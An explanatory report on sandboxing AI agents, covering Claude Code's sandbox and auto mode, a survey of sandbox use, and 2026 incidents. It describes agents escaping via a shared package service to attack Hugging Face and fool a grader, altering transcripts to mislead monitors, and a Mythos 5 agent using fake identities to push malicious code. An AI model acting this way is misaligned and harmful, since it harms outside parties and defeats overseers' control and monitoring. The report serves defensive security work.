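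Anthropic's staff saw 84% fewer permission prompts in Claude Code after the company added its sandbox, though other people's results may differ. The figure doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevented. Prompts become less frequent because commands inside the sandbox can't do much damage, so they can run without approval. Someone who used to see 100 prompts would now see about 16, mostly for requests to go beyond the sandbox's limits, and could reasonably read each one. Without the sandbox, frequent prompts tend to wear people out, which makes their approvals less useful.

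OpenAI's results with Operator suggest that approvals work better when they are limited to a few clear decisions. People can easily judge whether they want to send a particular email, but they have much more trouble judging whether a long command is safe. Even someone who reads a deletion command carefully may not know that the folder contains a junction.

Anthropic found that experienced users let the agent act without approving each step about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt it more often while it is working. This is a sensible way to supervise an agent that drifts slowly from its task, but it fails when the damage is fast. In the September case, Claude Code was deleting more than 450 files a second, and the agent in Cursor did its damage in nine seconds.

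OpenClaw's developers describe approvals as a check on what the operator intends, and say that approvals don't cover every way a program might load other code. For a strong boundary, they recommend a sandbox or a separate host.

### Automated approval

In Claude Code's auto mode, software approves the safer actions so that the user sees fewer prompts. Anthropic reports that auto mode catches roughly 83% of "overeager" behaviours, meaning actions that go further than the user wanted, before they take effect.

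The remaining 17% get through. If an agent attempted one overeager action a week, about nine a year would take effect. Most would probably be minor, such as editing a file the user hadn't mentioned, but the percentage doesn't measure how serious they are. It also doesn't measure how well auto mode resists an attacker who writes text to deceive it, or how often it blocks harmless actions. If the reviewer blocked too many of those, users would again face the interruptions it was meant to remove.

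Unlike a tired person, auto mode checks the hundredth action as carefully as the first, and it works while the user is asleep. Anthropic designed it for situations where limits on the environment aren't available. A reviewer that catches five harmful actions in six is a good second layer behind a sandbox, but it seems inadequate as the only protection for a disk full of family photographs.

### How many people use a sandbox

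Prasakis argues that most people who use coding agents don't run them in a sandbox. The evidence is an informal online survey with 80 responses, 68 of them from people who use coding agents.

| Have you used an isolation environment for AI coding agents? | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, currently | 26 | 38.2% |
| Yes, but stopped | 7 | 10.3% |
| Never | 35 | 51.5% |

Prasakis recruited people through his own professional network, a start-up community in Zurich, and student forums at Georgia Tech. A third of the agent users worked in cybersecurity. Prasakis therefore thinks the true share of sandbox users is probably well below 38.2%, and treats the results as anecdotal. Even a random sample of 68 people would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

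The question may also have missed some sandbox users. Of the 35 people who said they had never used an isolation environment, seven explained that the sandbox built into their coding agent was sufficient. If those seven had it switched on, 33 of the 68 (49%) were using some kind of sandbox. Codex users may not have noticed theirs, because it is on by default. So the survey supports the claim that many technically skilled people run agents without isolation, but it doesn't firmly establish that most do.

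Of the 35 people who had never used a sandbox, 21 said they had never considered it, 11 said they didn't know of any good options, and only four said they had looked into it and found it too difficult. The default setting may therefore matter more than better design, because people who have never thought about sandboxes won't turn one on, however easy it is.

Design matters more for keeping people who have already tried a sandbox. Six of the seven who had stopped using one said the security benefit wasn't worth the effort. Prasakis built SideKernel, a virtual machine for coding agents on a Mac, with such people in mind, and it deliberately relaxes some limits. It shares the current project folder automatically, so an agent can damage anything in it. It also makes network services that start inside the sandbox available on the host, which a malicious agent could exploit. The agent can reach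 a file elsewhere on the disk only if the user approves that file. SideKernel is weaker than a sealed machine, but it protects far more than running without a sandbox, as people do when they give up on a sealed one.

### When relaxing the limits is reasonable

An agent can safely have full access to a machine that has nothing on it worth losing. In Claude Code's web version, for example, each session has full access to its own server, and an outer sandbox isolates that server from everything else. Anthropic also supplies a container configuration so that Claude Code can run unattended. Both setups keep the agent isolated even though the user no longer approves each action.

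OpenClaw offers something similar with its cloud workers, temporary machines that carry out programming tasks. A worker receives credentials that expire after ten minutes and holds no lasting credentials for GitHub or a cloud provider. The conversation record stays on the gateway, so the user still has it after discarding the machine.

Such a machine still needs some network limits. An agent that can't hurt its owner may be able to attack other people's computers, and it can leak whatever files the user gave it for the task.

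Low-stakes work on an ordinary computer is less clear-cut. Suppose a programmer is building a small game and keeps a copy of the code on GitHub. If the agent ruins the project folder, the programmer downloads the code again and loses perhaps an hour. Approving a hundred commands might take longer than that, so skipping the approvals makes sense. Switching off the sandbox is harder to justify, because the agent could then also reach the programmer's tax records, which aren't backed up on GitHub.

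A separate computer is a popular compromise, and two people in Prasakis's survey used one. It protects the files on the main computer, but which accounts the agent can use matters just as much. OpenClaw's developers advise companies that share an agent to give it a dedicated machine with its own accounts, and never to sign that machine in to anyone's personal Apple or Google account. Yue's agent had its own Mac mini but was connected to her real inbox.

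## Does a sandbox hold when the model itself looks for a way out?

A sandbox can hold against a model that searches it for weaknesses, but some ordinary sandboxes have failed. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes through a service they all shared and broke into another company's servers. In a British government test the same month, a model attacked strangers over an internet connection that its testers had deliberately left open, so it did not need to escape. Security specialists disagree about whether better engineering is enough to contain such models.

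### What changes when the program can search

An agent that sends out a file because of a hidden instruction, or deletes the wrong folder by mistake, uses access it already has. A sandbox with the right settings prevents many of these failures. An agent that looks for a way out also tests those settings and the software that enforces them.

Malware attacks sandboxes too, but an ordinary malicious program contains only the methods its author put into it. An agent can read an error message and try something else, look up how a component works, or combine two weaknesses that seemed harmless separately. Even an agent built without hostile intent may look for a way out because it can't complete its task inside the sandbox.

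The number of agents matters as much as their skill. Suppose each agent has one chance in a thousand of finding a particular flaw. A single agent will probably never find it. If 10,000 agents run at once, at least one is almost certain to find it, and on average ten will. If the agents can't communicate, ten sandboxes fail. If they can, the other 9,990 may follow. (The one in a thousand is invented, but OpenAI did launch tens of thousands of agents at once in the July test.)

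### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report give the company's account of the incident. Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the evidence. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did and wrote.

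The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each received a program with a particular weakness and had to exploit it to retrieve a hidden answer, called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the limits of its models' hacking ability, so it had turned off the filters that block hacking in its products. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

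Each agent had its own sandbox, with no direct connection to the internet and no permitted way to contact other agents. But it could reach an internal service that downloaded software packages from the internet and supplied them to agents. Agents found that they could leave messages for one another on this service. They also found flaws in it that its maker hadn't known about, and used them to reach the internet.

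Between July 8 and July 13, roughly 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files to this improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and accessed a limited amount of internal data.

Wijk and colleagues believe the agents achieved things together that even a very long-running agent could not have achieved alone. The agents divided up the work, and one coordinated hundreds of others. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others.

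### Why the agents attacked

Many of the tasks were impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's own runs, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents could stop once they finished a solvable task, but few of those with an impossible one ever gave up, and they kept looking for alternatives.

Within hours, the agents on the board had found a shortcut to the flags. But they had also read the published paper about the test and concluded that an automated grader would check how they obtained each flag. They set out to deceive the grader, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the agents could have received full marks without the break-in by submitting the flags they already had.

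The agents' private reasoning shows that many recognised the attack as out of scope and joined anyway. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90% took part. One agent hesitated because nobody had authorised it to touch Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. A few refused, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical".

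This account has some weaknesses. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts to examine, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read them. They say they can't rule out that it misled them. OpenAI also set the scope and could remove non-public information, though the investigators say they noted any removal important to their conclusions.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

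The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was outside the investigators' scope, so the history of the warnings comes mostly from OpenAI itself.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet | OpenAI now says some early signals should have led it to act sooner |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to ExploitGym agents and their message board | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
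| July 4–5 | The agents' traffic crashed the package service, and staff found that someone had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the flaw it had found and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual use of the service's credentials | OpenAI stopped the test and connected it to the Hugging Face break-in the next day |

The June 27 entry is the most troubling because staff had correctly identified what was happening. OpenAI says that a week later, the leaders handling the crash didn't know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. Rebuilding the service happened to erase the board, but agents created a new one within about a day of the restart.

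Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. It locked the remaining agents out on July 13 and announced the incident on July 16, four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. By July 19, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research computing clusters, and that activity triggered the final alert.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI removed the package service from that part of its research systems. It now requires high-risk code from models to run in virtual machines, with separate network limits around the sandbox and the whole cluster. Any supporting service that agents can still reach has to be isolated, restricted or replaced.

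OpenAI also extended its monitoring of chains of thought, the working notes a model writes before it acts. It already monitored many training runs this way, but not these tests. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It made that estimate afterwards, when it knew what to look for, so the estimate is probably somewhat optimistic.

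Staff now have clearer authority to stop a test. OpenAI aims to notify them within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. That would have been fast enough in July, when about eleven hours passed between the first agent extracting data from a Hugging Face server and another agent running its own commands on one.

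OpenAI is also training its models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken, and to distrust instructions from other agents that have no authority to give them.

### Mythos 5 and the open internet connection

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the hacking abilities of new models on simulated networks, where an agent has to find a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, the institute ran seven models 122 times in July 2026. It gave them internet access so they could download tools, and the developers' filters against hacking were off. In ten of the runs, agents took actions against real people or organisations.

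| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Separate actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly questioned the contribution, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. A sandbox did help in this incident, but it belonged to a member of the public, who suspected that the code was malicious and opened it only there.

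AISI found no resulting harm, but says the margin was sometimes narrow and depended on alert people rather than a technical barrier. The activity began on July 25. AISI's general security monitoring detected it on July 28, when data left a test machine through an anonymity network, and staff stopped every run within an hour.

AISI says that no agent escaped its sandbox or tried to attack the institute's own systems. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It now requires testers to justify internet access. It is also adding finer network limits, monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and checks that every task has a legitimate solution.

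### The boundary and the model's conduct

The agent could reach strangers because the connection was open. If it had been closed, the agent could have written the same messages, but nobody would have received them. The set-up may also have encouraged the agent to look outside the sandbox. In several runs, a faulty prompt led it to conclude that it couldn't solve the task without exceeding its limits, and the instructions didn't specifically rule out deceiving people.

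But the agent also behaved this way in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task properly. The other models had internet access in the same exercise too, so access alone probably doesn't explain the differences between models. This comparison is imperfect because the nine Mythos 5 runs weren't independent. Most of the 17 actions belonged to a single line of activity, and one agent left public messages that later agents found and used. The weaker models may also have lacked the skill to attempt such an attack.

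*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026), published in October, describes a simulated replay of the incident. Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not reduce how often it attacked. The full study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5, but models from other companies gave similar results.

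Anthropic published its own assessment the same day and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the company also described it as severe overreach. So Anthropic doesn't treat the open connection as an excuse.

Anthropic had four incidents of its own in which a faulty boundary explains more of what happened. In each, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to another organisation's real systems during a hacking test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the instructions told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A model that has been told this has a much better reason to think its targets are imaginary.

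These four cases also show how hard it is to find such incidents afterwards. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of them. It missed a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have internet access, including the fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no further cases as serious.

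OpenAI measured how much the model's conduct depended on its instructions, using a new test of how often a model attacks surrounding systems during ExploitGym. With the instructions and harness from OpenAI's products, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold compared with the sparse set-up the company used for research. These experiments, which OpenAI calls preliminary, suggest that a few paragraphs of instructions would have prevented most of the attempts. But with tens of thousands of agents running, some could still occur even at a hundredth of the original rate.

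### A sandbox with a deliberate gap

Testers can measure a model's behavior separately by leaving a gap in a sandbox and observing how often the model uses it. Anthropic did this with three of its models. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) gives the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

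| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside credentials or files |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Anthropic weakened this sandbox on purpose, so the figures measure how often a model crosses a boundary when it can, not how well any sandbox holds. The two newer models do so about a twelfth as often as Mythos 5, and the difference between those two is too small to mean much.

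A rate of 3.1% is still high for a large group of agents. If 1,200 agents each had a similar opportunity, about 37 would take it. In the Hugging Face attack, one agent's discovery was enough to bring in hundreds of others.

### When the model suspects a test

Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion that it was in a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that an early version of the model considered the possibility of an alignment test in 96% of cases. That figure comes from a different test from Anthropic's, and it may include cases where the model considered the possibility without believing it.

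A model may behave well because it suspects that someone is watching. If Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in half of Anthropic's scenarios and never crossed the boundary in those, its overall rate of 3.1% would mean a rate of 6.2% in the other half. If it suspected a test in nine out of ten scenarios instead, its rate in the rest would be 31%, not far below Mythos 5's 39%. These assumptions are extreme, since a suspicious model might have behaved properly anyway, but the published percentage alone can't rule them out.

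Suspicion can also make a model behave worse. In the AISI incident, Mythos 5 reasoned that the people it was deceiving were part of the exercise. A model that thinks nothing is real may do things it would refuse to do to a real person, and the test would then overstate the danger. A tester who sees a low rate therefore can't tell whether to adjust it up or down.

In AISI's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 but said more often that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of the test explains the lower attack rate. Both could have contributed.

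Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model writes in its reasoning that the situation is simulated. This seems right, especially for a model that often has poor reasons for believing that. The recommendation doesn't help when a model suspects a simulation and behaves well.

### The case for better engineering

Many of the failures in these incidents were ordinary. Large numbers of OpenAI's agents shared a login for the package service. The company had monitoring that might have caught the attack but wasn't using it there. Staff who noticed the message board let the test continue. AISI left its connection open, and Anthropic's test partner opened one by mistake.

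Waseem Ahmed, head of engineering at the company Secure, says of the AISI incident in IT Brief UK that "'AI went rogue' misses it". He attributes the agent's behaviour to its pursuit of a goal, not to a loss of control in the popular sense. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* observes that the hacking incidents all occurred during tests of hacking ability, with safeguards deliberately turned off. On this view, testers created unusually dangerous conditions and then failed to contain them, and both mistakes can be fixed.

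This argument works best for the AISI case, where a closed connection would have been enough. It is less convincing for OpenAI's, because the company had tested its sandbox and the agents got out through flaws nobody knew about. Routine patching could not have closed them all in advance. OpenAI concluded that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust".

### Green on shared services

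Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, argues that agents in separate sandboxes can still influence one another through the services they share. Green (2026) recounts in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that OpenAI's agents left notes for one another on the one service they could use to reach the outside. Every sandbox could have been working as designed when the first agent left a note there. OpenAI's report confirms that the original message board required no flaw, only the access that every agent already had.

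OpenAI's package service did not satisfy Lampson's rule that a confined program may call only programs that are trusted or also confined. The service had internet access, so it was not confined, and it turned out not to deserve trust.

OpenAI's answer is to remove or isolate shared services, which seems to deal with most of the problem inside a company's own systems. Agents would find it much harder to pass messages through a service they can read from but not write to, and they couldn't do so at all if each had its own copy. But running thousands of copies costs money, and some agents need to share work to be useful.

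This answer is harder to apply to the AISI incident, because Mythos 5 agents in separate runs found one another's messages on GitHub, and no tester can give each agent its own copy of the public internet. Keeping the agents apart would mean preventing them from posting anything, which would also prevent much legitimate work.

Green also cites evidence from OpenAI's alignment researchers that models will pass on prompt injections that copy themselves from one agent to the next, though nobody has yet seen this happen outside a laboratory. An agent could use such an injection to spread harmful instructions without leaving its sandbox. In late September, a month after OpenAI described its new controls, the company paused training of its latest internal model because an agent had found a way to contact an outside chatbot, though this time the engineers caught it.

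### Schneier on virtual machines

OpenAI now requires virtual machines for risky code, and Anthropic relies on one in Cowork. But *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) opens with "It won't work". Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, quotes a researcher who had set GPT-5.6-Cyber to escape from an off-the-shelf virtual machine. The model succeeded often enough to remove the researcher's doubts. The researcher concluded that such machines have too much attack surface, meaning too many features in which an attacker might find a flaw. Even giving the virtual machine a display added weaknesses that the agent could use.

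Anthropic observed that mature components like the hypervisor have been dependable, but general-purpose virtual machines also contain old features that few people need or examine. According to a commenter on Schneier's post, a maintainer of one affected program said a faulty feature was needed only for early-2000s versions of Windows and should be retired.

The researcher objects only to ordinary virtual machines. Another commenter quotes a passage, apparently from the same article, about a test of Firecracker, which its developers built with few features and a focus on security. The agent froze the whole computer but did not escape, though the author allows that it might have with more time. One experiment can't establish that Firecracker is safe, but it suggests that removing features helps more than simply choosing a virtual machine over a container.

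### How far layers and monitoring can go

OpenAI's main reply to all of this is to use several independent layers. If an agent has a 5% chance of getting past each of two layers, and getting past one doesn't help with the other, its chance of getting past both is 0.25%. That is a great improvement for one agent, but among 10,000 agents, about 25 would still get through. The layers also have to be independent. If agents can reach the same faulty service from behind both, the second layer adds almost nothing.

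The layers therefore need monitoring, so that people can act when an agent has broken through the first layer and is still working on the second. OpenAI has also added tripwires, which are decoys with no legitimate use that raise an alarm when anything accesses them. It regularly uses its own models to attack its sandboxes.

Monitoring also has weaknesses. Agents on OpenAI's message board developed ways to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. Wijk and colleagues found such alterations in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. All were small, obvious experiments, and the transcripts still recorded the steps the agents took to prepare them. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The agents were trying to fool the automated grader rather than people, but a method that fools the grader might also fool people.

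A monitor that reads only a model's messages to its user could miss a great deal. In earlier AISI tests, researchers gave models a history in which the models had already begun to sabotage a piece of work. When Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its private reasoning and its visible account disagreed in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for two older Claude models. Reading the chain of thought helps expose such disagreements. But if a model concludes there, on poor grounds, that its victims are imaginary, a monitor may accept the excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such reasoning could make monitoring harder.

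The write-up of the Firecracker test also recommends limiting how long an agent runs and giving it a fresh environment each time. OpenAI's data support the time limit, since agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to find and use the message board. But testers give a model a large budget to find out the most it can do, so a strict limit would leave them knowing less about the models that most need containing.
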